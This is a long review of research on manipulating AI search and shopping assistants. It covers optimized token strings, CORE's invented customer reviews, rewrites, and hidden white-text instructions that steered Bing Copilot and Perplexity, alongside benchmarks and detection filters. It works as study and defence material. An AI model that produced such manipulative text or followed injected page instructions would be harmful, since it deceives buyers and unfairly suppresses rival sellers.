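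The researchers tested Sonar with passages they had developed against GPT-4 Turbo, without tuning them on Sonar. They repeated each passage 15 times across the page in case the system read only fragments. Products still rose by nearly three places on average, so the passages also worked on another company's model, even though the researchers couldn't inspect the system that read pages for it.

They also tried Perplexity's public website with a Smeg blender, but call the result anecdotal. The site accepted only three of their addresses. Without the inserted text, it hesitated to recommend any of the three blenders and drew on other sources. With the text, it consistently recommended the Smeg, and two of the answers repeated a sentence from it word for word. That repetition is good evidence that the text caused the change, though it comes from a handful of answers in May 2024.

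In both tests the researchers gave Perplexity the page addresses, so neither test shows whether it would have found the altered pages through its own search. The researchers checked this indirectly by comparing embeddings of the pages before and after insertion. The median similarity was 0.93, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.47 for pairs of different pages. An altered page would probably match many of the same queries as the original, but the researchers didn't run a retriever to test this.

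Pfrommer and colleagues argue that this kind of manipulation deserves more attention than the harmful chatbot answers that researchers usually study. Someone who wants harmful text can already get it from an open model on rented hardware, while companies have a strong and lasting financial reason to raise their products' rankings. The paper cites an estimate that the SEO industry is worth more than $80 billion. Manipulated recommendations are also harder to spot than harmful text. A list of blenders looks harmless whichever blender comes first, so a filter that scans answers for harmful content won't catch the manipulation, and a user who never sees the unaltered pages can't know what the order should have been.

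### CORE and the 80% figure

Jin and colleagues report the highest success rates of this group, for a method called CORE. The best type of inserted text put the target first 80.3% of the time, in the top three 86.6% and in the top five 91.4%, averaged over 15 product categories and four models. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, which are much more capable than Llama-2, although newer models have since replaced them.

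CORE comes in three versions. The simplest adds a string of about 20 tokens, much like an STS. The researchers don't have the commercial models' weights, so they show a stand-in, Llama-3.1-8B, a few of the commercial model's recommendations to imitate, and then tune the string on it. They adjust the string as numbers and then convert it to the nearest real tokens, which loses part of the effect.

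The other two versions produce readable text and revise it using feedback. A model receives the shopper's request, all ten products and the name of the target, and drafts an argument for ranking the target first. The program adds the draft to the target's listing and asks the commercial model for a ranking. An optimizing model then compares that ranking with the desired one and revises the draft. This repeats until the rankings are similar enough or the program reaches its maximum number of attempts. In the reasoning version, the text compares the products step by step. In the review version, the text is a customer's account of buying the product and comparing it with alternatives. Producing the text for one product took three to five rounds on average and cost between one and six cents.

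Jin and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of ranking, in which an item's chance of coming first depends on its text and its place in the retrieved list:

$$\log P(\text{first}) = f(T, q) - \lambda k + c$$

The function $f$ scores how well the text $T$ suits the query $q$, $k$ is the item's position, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each place further down, and $c$ is a constant. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the paper's example value, an item in tenth position is about 15 times less likely to come first than the same item in first position, and its text has to make up the difference. The formula is an assumption, and the paper's experiments don't estimate $\lambda$.

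### How the candidates reached the models

Jin and colleagues describe their four models as having search capabilities, but none of them searched in the main experiment. The researchers collected 200 Amazon products in each category. For each product, they ran an Amazon search and pasted the top ten results into the prompt as JSON. The prompt told the model to rank the products using only that information. The target was always the tenth result, so Amazon's search had already selected it from the full catalogue. Like the coffee machine experiment, this one measures what happens after retrieval.

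Success meant a place in the top one, three or five. Starting from tenth place makes the task harder, because the models tend to follow the order they receive and the text has to overcome that. The paper doesn't make clear how the models ranked the unedited listings. It reports a baseline of exactly 0% for every model and category, even for the top five, and says that it uses "the original ranking as the baseline". If that means Amazon's order, the tenth product scores zero by definition, and the baseline doesn't measure what the models would have done with the unedited listing.

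If the baseline comes from the models' own rankings, it is surprisingly low. The researchers' formula predicts that the tenth product would come first about 5% of the time, and Chen and Koudas found that Gemini's model cited sources at much the same rate wherever they appeared. Either way, the reported success rates are large, but it is uncertain how much of that success is due to the inserted text. Jin and colleagues also don't report a test that adds neutral text of the same length, which would show how much a listing gains from length alone.

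They did compare CORE with earlier methods. This table shows how often the target came first in the home and kitchen category:

| Inserted text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS, tuned on Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Tree of Attacks, using Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 29.5% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| CORE string, tuned on Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
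| CORE reasoning, tuned on the tested model | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| CORE review, tuned on the tested model | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| CORE reasoning, tuned on GPT-4o | – | 63.0% | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| CORE review, tuned on GPT-4o | – | 68.0% | 67.5% | 58.0% |

The earlier methods had to transfer from a small open model, while the readable versions of CORE could query the model that would judge them. Wen and colleagues warn about this kind of unequal access. It particularly disadvantages the tree search, which Pfrommer and colleagues designed to learn from the target model's answers. The last two rows are fairer to the older methods because CORE's text also had to transfer. It lost between 14.5 and 25 percentage points but still did far better than the strings. Even this comparison is uneven, though, because GPT-4o is a much stronger starting point than Llama-3.1-8B.

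The same table gives some support to Kumar and Lakkaraju's expectation that their strings would transfer. A string tuned on a small open model put the last product first in nearly a third of lists on commercial models it was not tuned on. In two other categories, tools and electronics, the rate was between 22.5% and 29%.

The readable versions also worked outside shopping. Jin and colleagues used them to promote the last of ten passages retrieved for a general question and the last of ten travel itineraries for a city. The target came first in roughly 70% to 80% of cases.

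### Persuasion that looks like a review

An STS is easy for a person to notice. In a test by Jin and colleagues, 20 people judged 98.5% of the string listings to be manipulated, along with 62% of the reasoning listings. They judged only 18% of the review listings to be manipulated, not far above the 12% for unaltered listings. The review text, which reads like a customer's opinion, was also among the most effective.

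The inserted text was also untrue. The prompt tells the model to write as if it had bought the product and compared it with others. The paper's example, for an air fryer, claims six months of use and criticizes several rival brands by name. A business that published such text would be publishing a fake review. The experiment doesn't show how well a genuine review would do, because the optimizer generated every review in it.

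The researchers don't all regard this work as a study of wrongdoing. Kumar and Lakkaraju call a vendor's use of an STS more benign than attacks that produce harmful content, though they warn that it could distort competition. Jin and colleagues present CORE partly as a way for small businesses to move up from the bottom of the search results, but acknowledge that it exposes a risk of manipulation. The University of Illinois' *CORE Explained*, a summary by the same team, presents the method as a step-by-step way to improve visibility and calls the review text "review-style supporting evidence" without mentioning that the model invents the purchase.

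In CORE, Jin and colleagues also tested competing insertions by giving one product a string, one a reasoning passage and one a review. Whether the reasoning passage or the review, the two readable versions, did better depended largely on which one the model read first. When the review came first in the list and the reasoning passage second, the review's product won 73% to 75% of the time. When the reasoning passage came first and the review last, the reasoning passage's product won 64% to 68% of the time and the review's product won 27% to 30%.

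## The case that rewriting does little, and less when rivals copy it

When Jin and colleagues tested different kinds of inserted text against each other, the winner depended largely on which one the model read first. Sceptics about GEO think reading order matters even more for ordinary rewrites, and that a page gains far more from being near the top of the list an engine passes to its model than from a change of tone or an added quotation. They also argue that an edit that works stops helping once competitors make the same one.

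### Ten rewrites in six domains

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues ran the main experiment behind this view in *C-SEO Bench* (2025). They call GEO conversational search engine optimization, or C-SEO. Earlier experiments had each covered a single task, so the team built two tasks, with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in total.

In the product task, a model reads about ten descriptions, recommends the best five and gives its reasons. The products are Amazon goods, Steam video games, or books. In the question task, the model answers from a handful of sources and cites them. The sources are web pages found for real Google questions, news articles about a single event, or short extracts from both sides of a debate.

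The researchers tested eight of the nine rewrites from 2023, leaving out keyword stuffing, and added two of their own. "Content improvement" combines the older rewrites in one prompt. "LLM guidance" adds a short, structured summary to the top of the otherwise unchanged page. GPT-4o mini did all the rewriting, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers.

They measured success by the order in which the answer cites its sources:

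$$\Delta = \text{rank}_{\text{before}} - \text{rank}_{\text{after}}$$

A coffee-machine page that moves from the fourth source cited to the second gains two places. To check whether such gains could be due to chance, the study used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each page's rank before and after the edit. It also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when many methods are tested at once, since some would otherwise appear to work by luck.

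This table gives the average number of places gained when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers:

| Change to one page | Amazon | Games | Books | Web | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Added references | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Added quotations | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Better fluency | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
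| Added statistics | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Content improvement | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| LLM guidance | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| No edit, moved to first in the context | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

The results for the three remaining rewrites (unusual words, technical terms and simpler language) all fell between −0.10 and 0.11. Of the 60 combinations of rewrite and domain, only three showed a statistically significant gain: LLM guidance for Amazon products and for games, and content improvement for Amazon products. No rewrite significantly helped with questions.

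An average change near zero can conceal gains and losses for individual products. LLM guidance left 61% of Amazon products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. A seller who used it on one listing would most likely see no change, but there is a real risk that the listing would drop.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite produced a significant gain, and all ten lowered the rank of Amazon products, by 0.29 to 0.82 places. The researchers tested only for improvement, so they don't report whether these losses are significant, but with 500 queries, drops of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's summary of the rewrites as "largely ineffective" therefore understates the harm for that model and that kind of product.

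Puerto and colleagues used only GPT-4o mini for their rewrites, and a stronger model might have done better with the same ten instructions. In Bagga and colleagues' shopping experiment, GPT-4o mini's rewrites lowered listings on average with a plain prompt, while GPT-5's raised them, but by little more than half a place out of ten. Advocates and sceptics have measured effects of roughly similar size in shopping lists, and they disagree partly about whether to call them large.

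### Moving the page instead of editing it

The last row of the table comes from a separate test, in which Puerto and colleagues left the text alone and moved the page to the front of the model's context. For Amazon products, this gained nearly eight times as many places as the best rewrite. Moving the page to second position gained 1.78 places and to third 0.67, while moving it to fourth gained almost nothing. The effect was weaker with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but moving the page to first position still gained between 0.31 and 1.61 places across the six domains. The benefit may be smaller still with Gemini's model, which barely responded to position in Chen and Koudas's tests.

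Puerto and colleagues label this condition "SEO" and conclude that traditional SEO remains essential. The comparison favours SEO because they moved the page straight to the top of the list, the best result SEO could achieve, without testing any SEO technique. A page picked at random from a list of ten starts between fifth and sixth on average, so moving it to the front takes it past four or five competitors. Few shops could manage that by improving their links and page titles. A fair comparison would give two sellers equal budgets, one for SEO and one for rewriting, and see whose page ended up higher in the answer.

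Google says ordinary SEO also serves its AI features. This partly supports the sceptics, because a site that follows that advice should need no separate GEO programme for Google. But the advice doesn't show how much rewriting changes an answer, and it doesn't cover other companies' engines. ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages from outside Google's top results, so a high rank in Google may not move a page up ChatGPT's list.

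### Why the 2023 results looked better

In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues reported gains of up to 40% from several of the same rewrites. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement. Aggarwal's team measured the share of an answer's words that were based on a source, which can grow without the model citing the source any earlier. If an answer cites a coffee-machine guide third, and a rewrite leads the model to draw three sentences from it instead of one, the guide's share rises sharply but it is still cited third.

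This explanation is plausible. However, eight of the nine rewrites in the 2023 data raised the position-adjusted score, which contradicts Puerto and colleagues' further claim that scores generally fell when Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted for position. If that claim were right, the two papers would agree. Instead, they report different effects, on different measures and with different models and pages.

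The age of the 2023 model probably isn't the whole reason, since the fluency rewrite still worked when Wu and colleagues repeated it with newer models. Martinez argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes, and objects to citing *C-SEO Bench* as a refutation of GEO. Which outcome matters depends on the writer's aim. A shop in a ranked list of products wants to come first, so citation order is the better measure. A charity that wants its health advice to reach readers may care more about how much of the answer draws on its page.

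In his survey of studies, Martinez finds that the most reproducible influences are a page's position in the context and how closely its topic matches the query. General rewriting advice transfers poorly from one setting to another. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tests LLM guidance again, comparing it with inserted strings and other methods under the same conditions.

### Relevance counts for more than signs of credibility

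An earlier experiment on disputed facts had already shown that matching the query matters. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested which of two conflicting web pages a model's answer would follow. The researchers had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage from each.

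A model received a question and two passages that supported opposite answers, with an instruction to use only those passages. Its answer showed which one had won. The researchers scored each passage by its win rate:

$$\text{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p_{\text{yes}}$ is a passage that supports "yes", $P_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of passages that support "no", and $f$ is the model's answer. A passage that wins three of four comparisons has a win rate of 75%. The experiment compared each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders.

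Readability and variety of vocabulary had no relationship to win rate in any of the five models. How closely a passage matched the question in meaning was strongly related to win rate in every model except GPT-4. That exception matters because GPT-4 was the most capable of the five and the results are now more than two years old.

Wan and colleagues also edited the passages, which is better evidence of cause. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they barely changed the content. One of these edits only added a line at the top saying that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself.

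People look for references and a neutral tone when they judge whether to trust a page, but both had little effect on these models. This undercuts the theory that engines favor pages that human readers would find more credible. It doesn't show that editing is useless, since a single line at the top of the page worked. LLM guidance, the most successful rewrite in *C-SEO Bench*, also works by stating at the start what the page is about.

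That line would be harder for a seller to write than it was for the researchers, who knew the exact question. A seller can guess that people will ask for "the best budget coffee machine", but it can't put every possible request at the top of its page.

Wan and colleagues also showed models one passage at a time and asked them to rate from one to five how convincing it was. The ratings had little connection to which passages won. A model's stated reasons for preferring a text are therefore weak evidence of what sways it. This is a problem for methods such as AutoGEO that begin by asking a model to explain an engine's choices.

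### What happens when everyone rewrites

Most GEO experiments edit one page and leave its competitors alone. Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of edited pages from one to ten and averaged the gain across the edited pages. They tested the two best rewriting methods, LLM guidance and content improvement, on Amazon products and games. The average gain fell steadily as more pages were rewritten and approached zero when all of them were.

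If every page has a place in the list, ten pages can't all move up, so the average gain must be zero when every page is rewritten, however good the method is. The result shows that early adopters gain at the expense of others, but it isn't separate evidence that rewriting is weak.

A simple model also shows why falling gains don't remove the reason to rewrite. Suppose there are $n$ pages, $k$ of them rewritten, and that rewriting raises a page's chance of ranking above any unedited rival by $\delta$. On average, the pages then move by:

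$$\text{rewritten page: } +\delta(n-k) \qquad \text{unedited page: } -\delta k$$

With ten pages and $\delta = 0.04$, a lone adopter gains 0.36 of a place, which matches the figure for LLM guidance on Amazon products. When five pages adopt, each gains 0.20, and when all ten do, none gains. A seller who holds out against nine adopters loses 0.36 of a place and can recover it by rewriting. In this model, rewriting is worth 0.36 of a place to each seller whatever the others do, so all of them pay for the work and end up where they started.

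A seller might try to escape this by choosing edits that competitors haven't made. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) takes this approach and selects combinations of rewrites with competitors in mind. Its prompt for adding statistics forbids invented numbers, which the 2023 experiment did not guard against. However, the prompt provides only the page's own text as a source for new numbers.

### Hidden instructions and the prisoner's dilemma

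At worst, rewriting returns sellers to their starting positions, but stronger methods can leave all of them worse off. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed this on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Perplexity, and the interfaces through which GPT-4 and Claude 3 choose plugins (outside tools that a model can call). All were live products at the time.

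The search tests used 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories. Some pages contained instructions to the model in tiny white text that visitors wouldn't see. One instruction was to mention only that page's camera because it was the best to buy.

With two comparable cameras and no hidden text, Bing always recommended both. When one camera's page carried a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending it every time, so the attack worked by reducing its rival's recommendations. Attacks also helped the invented cameras compete with real ones from well-known brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, raising the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

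The largest effect came from plugins, where an altered description made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as a comparable competitor. In some cases, its selection rate rose from zero to more than 90%. Ordinary praise, such as calling a plugin the best source of news on the internet, wasn't enough. The descriptions that worked made extreme false claims, including that the makers of rival plugins had been involved in human trafficking. These results fit the sceptics' view of mild edits, but they also show that changing a plugin's description can still have a very large effect.

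Once one seller gains this way, the others have a reason to copy it. The table below shows the incentives for two sellers of coffee machines. The numbers are illustrative and give sales per 100 shoppers, with seller A's first:

| | Seller B leaves its page alone | Seller B hides an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A leaves its page alone** | 40, 40 | 10, 70 |
| **Seller A hides an instruction** | 70, 10 | 25, 25 |

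Hiding an instruction raises A's sales from 40 machines to 70 if B leaves its page alone, and from 10 to 25 if B hides one too. The same is true for B, so each does better by attacking whatever the other does. But when both attack, each sells 25 machines instead of the 40 it would have sold if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the last cell were 40, 40, the table would describe the zero-sum contest in *C-SEO Bench*, leaving out the cost of rewriting.

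Nestaas and colleagues observed the same pattern with four competing pages. A page did better by attacking, no matter how many of the others had attacked, but when all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. All the sellers can lose sales this way because an assistant doesn't have to recommend anything. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend any page when several contained attacks.

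The researchers' invented products ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so in the main search tests they had to name their own website in the query. To get around this, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which search engines already ranked highly. The footnote claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. When they asked general questions about the laboratory, Bing repeated the gist of the claim in all five trials. GPT-4o, used through Perplexity, did the same in all eight trials in which it read the page, and it never cited the laboratory's official site. The samples are small and date from 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers that it was building further protections.

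### Who loses when nobody gains

Sellers who don't rewrite their pages lose out when their rivals do. Some people find the sceptics' argument about rivalry reassuring, because if every seller's edits cancel out, the final ranking should look much as it did before and buyers should be no worse off. But that assumes every seller takes part. In the arithmetic above, the last page to rewrite loses as many places as the first adopter gained. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which tested competition between brands, found a more severe loss. When every brand adopted the same strategy, the individual payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the paper's scale, but brands that stayed out received no recommendations.

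Text on a page unrelated to a seller or its competitor can also harm the seller. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one news page to promote a different outlet and suppress the rest. It worked on Bing in up to 25% of trials, and in 80% of the successful ones the answer didn't mention the page that carried the instruction. Traditional SEO offers few ways to push a competitor down like this.

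Buyers also have a problem if they can't tell which parts of an answer come from text written to sell. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names undisclosed commercial influence and the concentration of influence in a few sources as GEO's two main dangers. Both can arise even if no seller gains a lasting advantage.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, tried to estimate the cost to buyers with a simulation of six sellers, one platform and a shopping agent. The agent is a formula rather than a language model. It gives each product $i$ a score and is more likely to buy products that score higher:

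$$U_i = \alpha q_i - \beta p_i + B_i$$

Here $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights the agent puts on them. $B_i$ is the sum of the agent's biases toward products that are high in the list, carry a badge, have a manipulated description, or look good beside a deliberately poor alternative. Affonso bases the assumed size of each bias on published measurements, including Allouah and colleagues' experiments with shopping agents. He also fixes the six sellers' quality levels, from 0.90 to 0.20.

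The platform chooses how far to rank products by sellers' payments instead of by quality. Sellers choose how much to pay and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. Each learns by trial and error which choices bring the most profit, over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. The measure of buyers' welfare is consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who adapts to the agent's biases | Consumer surplus | Change |
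|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers and platform | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Competition among sellers helped buyers as long as the platform ranked by quality. Sellers of better products earned higher margins, so they could spend more on their descriptions, and manipulation pushed the agent toward good products. When the platform ranked purely by payment, sellers' manipulation cut consumer surplus by 69%. The main cause was the agent's bias toward high positions, which reduced surplus by 29.4% on its own. Buyers were better off when manipulation was the only active bias. Puerto and colleagues also found that order matters more than wording, but here the platform sets the order for its own profit.

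The finding that sellers' manipulation can help buyers depends on good sellers being able to afford more of it. CORE generated its text for a few cents per product, which the maker of a bad coffee machine could afford just as easily. The harm from joint adaptation is also partly built into the formula, which makes manipulated descriptions more effective in prominent positions. Affonso ran 82 variations and reports that the harm disappeared only when he removed the agent's biases, though no real language model made any of the purchases.

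## How the methods compare under one test

Inserted reviews win first place 80% of the time, some rewrites take up two-fifths of an answer, and others gain a third of a place. These results can't be ranked by strength because they come from different catalogues, prompts and models, and measure different things. *GEO-Bench* (2026), by Nimase, Chen and colleagues, tests tuned strings, persuasive snippets and ordinary rewrites on the same items, with the same ranking prompt and score. It is unrelated to GEO-bench (2023), the query set from Aggarwal and colleagues.

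### One prompt and one scale

The October version of the benchmark covers 15 methods. Three of them, the strategic text sequence (STS), RAF and StealthRank, need the ranker's weights. RAF and StealthRank, which came later than STS, also try to keep the added string readable. Another method is the search with feedback that Pfrommer and colleagues adapted from chatbot attacks. Zero-Shot prompts a language model once for a short sales snippet. The other ten are the rewrites from *C-SEO Bench*.

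The test uses 729 items from five earlier datasets, grouped into lists of seven to ten, for 83 lists in total. Most items are products, though the *C-SEO Bench* lists also include web pages, news articles and debate articles. Each item is the target in turn, while the others in its list keep their original text.

The ranker receives a request such as "I am looking for a blender", followed by the whole list, and orders every item from best to worst. The prompt also includes a statement that the user will probably choose the first item. Nimase and colleagues ran each list in ten shuffled orders, the same ten for every method, and took the target's median rank.

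The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the main ranking. They then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. They also used a cross-encoder, a conventional reranker that reads the query with one text at a time and scores how well they match.

The common score is normalized rank gain (NRG):

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L - 1}$$

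Here $r$ is the target's rank and $L$ is the length of the list. A coffee machine that rises from seventh to third in a list of ten scores $(7-3)/(10-1) = 4/9$, or 0.44. Going from last to first scores 1, and a fall in rank gives a negative score. An item the ranker leaves out counts as one place below last.

However, even a method that put every target first would have an average score of only about 0.5, because every item takes a turn as the target and so the average target starts near the middle of its list.

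### What each method gained

These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker. The last column counts targets that moved to first place from a lower position. Each dataset has equal weight in the averages.

| Method | What the writer used | Average NRG | Moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets only) | Ranker's weights | 0.013 | 0% |
| RAF | Ranker's weights | 0.026 | 6% |
| StealthRank | Ranker's weights | 0.031 | 10% |
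| Zero-Shot snippet | No access | 0.053 | 7% |
| LLM guidance | No access | 0.079 | 15% |
| Authoritative tone | No access | 0.083 | 9% |
| Added statistics | No access | 0.09 | 10% |
| Added references | No access | 0.10 | 12% |
| Added quotations | No access | 0.10 | 15% |
| Content improvement | No access | 0.125 | 22% |
| Search with feedback | Ranker's answers | 0.179 | 24% |

The four remaining rewrites (fluency, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words) scored between −0.01 and 0.02.

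In a list of ten, search with feedback raises a target about 1.6 places, content improvement about 1.1, and strings tuned on the model's weights less than a third of a place. Six rewrites work, which sceptics would not have predicted from *C-SEO Bench*, but the fluency rewrite, the one that requires no new facts, gained almost nothing. Inserted text puts at most a quarter of targets in first place, far below the success rates in the papers that introduced it.

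Part of that last gap comes from differences in the rules. Pfrommer and colleagues let their attacking model write passages that told the ranker what to do. *GEO-Bench* limits its attacking model to 60 words of natural product copy and forbids it from addressing the ranking system. The 0.179 therefore measures persuasion, and the benchmark provides little evidence about the hidden instructions that Nestaas and colleagues tested.

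The benchmark doesn't measure whether the new text is true. For one Tefal blender, the search produced a snippet with the claim that the motor "outshines the competition", including high-end models from Smeg and KitchenAid. Nothing in the original description supports this. RAF added a promotional phrase to the same blender's description, followed by the name of a competing Breville model.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Search with feedback moved 49% of targets to first place on a shortened version of Pfrommer and colleagues' product pages, 27% on the *C-SEO Bench* items, and none of the 30 invented products that Kumar and Lakkaraju released with STS. The method's overall rate would be about 40% instead of 24% if every target counted equally. Content improvement moved its targets down slightly on one small set of catalogues.

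RAF gained 0.18 on the shortened product pages, close to the best rewrites, but its score fell on two other datasets, so a paper that tested it only on the product pages would have reported a success.

The published STS program produced usable strings only for the 30 invented products, where it gained 0.013. Comparing that gain with the other methods' five-dataset averages makes STS look worse than it is. On the same 30 products, Zero-Shot and RAF each gained 0.020, search with feedback gained 0.050, and no method gained more than 0.063.

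The benchmark's design strongly affects the results. An earlier version tested only one target per list, or six targets for *C-SEO Bench*, and the authoritative rewrite had an NRG of 0.83 there. With all 60 items as targets and ten orders each, its NRG is 0.09. The October prompt for that rewrite is also somewhat milder, but six targets were too few to support the earlier figure.

### Why access to the weights didn't help

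A writer with the model's weights should have the advantage. But the tuned string $s^*$ has the lowest loss in one exact prompt, and the ranking depends on its loss in the prompt the system actually uses:

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \mathcal{L}(s \mid x_{\text{tuning}}) \qquad \text{but the rank depends on} \qquad \mathcal{L}(s^* \mid x_{\text{deployed}})$$

A string works if the prompt it was tuned on matches the prompt used in the test. RAF tunes its strings with a prompt that makes the model start a list of products in JSON, while the shared prompt calls for a plain numbered list. A jumble of tokens that makes one of these outputs likely won't necessarily do the same for the other. But a sentence saying that a blender is quieter than its rivals means the same thing in either prompt. The earlier version of *GEO-Bench* gives a similar explanation, that rankers reason about meaning while gradient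 methods work on tokens.

In the clearest example, strings from StealthRank's published program averaged 0.25 in the earlier version of the benchmark, but only 0.05 when Nimase and colleagues rescored them under the shared protocol. The program had also wrongly put chat markers meant for Llama-2 around the text during tuning. When Nimase and colleagues corrected the markers and tuned new strings, they averaged 0.031, so the wrong markers don't explain the low score.

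Search with feedback ran on the shared prompt and the same Llama ranker that produced the final scores, while the white-box methods were optimized on a different setup, so the results don't cleanly compare access to weights with access to queries. Still, real sellers face a similar asymmetry. A seller who queries a live shopping assistant gets answers produced under its hidden prompt, while one who tunes a string on a downloaded model has to guess that prompt.

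The methods with no access are a fairer comparison, because their writers knew neither the weights nor the prompt. Content improvement beat StealthRank by 0.094 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.130). The Zero-Shot snippet beat StealthRank by only 0.023, and that lead disappears if every target counts equally. Access to the weights seems to have brought no measurable benefit here, and it required more computing time, with StealthRank and RAF each taking 400 or more hours on graphics processors.

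The feedback search needed surprisingly few attempts, an average of 37 candidate snippets per target, each scored in two orders. By the search's own scores, 61% of the targets reached first place. In ten new orders, 78% of those targets still came first.

### Other rankers and other writers

The snippets found by searching against Llama worked about as well on other models. They gained 0.160 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.179 with Llama. CORE's readable text lost more of its effect when moved between commercial models, so the near-perfect transfer here may reflect how similar small open rankers are.

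The six rewrites that worked on Llama also beat the other four on every language-model ranker. The conventional reranker disagreed:

| Rewrite | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Added statistics | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Added references | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
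| Added quotations | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| LLM guidance | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Content improvement | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model, was the least affected by most of these edits. It also wrote all the rewrites, so if models strongly favoured their own prose, it should have favoured these texts more than the other models did.

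The last column matters for real engines because they often use a reranker to select which pages are passed to the language model. Adding quotations lowers a page by about one place in ten at that stage, then raises it by roughly the same amount or a little more at the language model stage, so the net gain could be zero. LLM guidance, which puts a short summary at the top of the page, helps with both kinds of ranker.

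Nimase and colleagues also varied the model that writes the text. For the Zero-Shot snippet, the gain was 0.017 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.053 with an 8-billion-parameter one. It did not increase further with a 14-billion-parameter model (0.051) or GPT-4o mini (0.042). The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also tied when used to write text for the feedback search.

Rewriting a whole page was harder, at least for LLM guidance, which gained 0.079 when GPT-4o mini wrote the summary and 0.032 when Qwen2.5-14B did. When Qwen was both writer and ranker, the method lowered the target's ranking.

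### What the filters caught

The benchmark tests three simple ways of spotting edited text. The first is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Nimase and colleagues divide the edited text's perplexity by the original's, so gibberish scores well above 1. STS strings averaged 9, and StealthRank's ranged from 3 to 5.5 across the datasets. Most rewrites scored below 1, meaning they were more predictable than the seller's original text. A perplexity filter would therefore catch STS and StealthRank, which barely work, but miss most rewrites, which are more effective.

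The second filter looks for words and phrases typical of promotion. It flagged 74% of the content-improvement rewrites, but also 5.6% of the untouched descriptions. The third uses a model to judge whether a description contains text meant to sway a ranking system. The researchers measured how well its scores separate edited from original text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.98 for added quotations, 0.96 for statistics and 0.93 for references, but only 0.72 for an authoritative tone.

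A filter can catch every edit by flagging every page, so filters should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. The table shows the average gain left after a filter removes the edits it flags. At its chosen threshold, the judge flags about 6% of original descriptions. The combined filter, which flags a text if either the judge or the keyword list does, flags about 10%.

| Method | Gain with no filter | Left after the judge | Left after judge and keywords |
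|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback, 8-billion writer | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Search with feedback, 14-billion writer | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Content improvement | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Added references | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Added quotations | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
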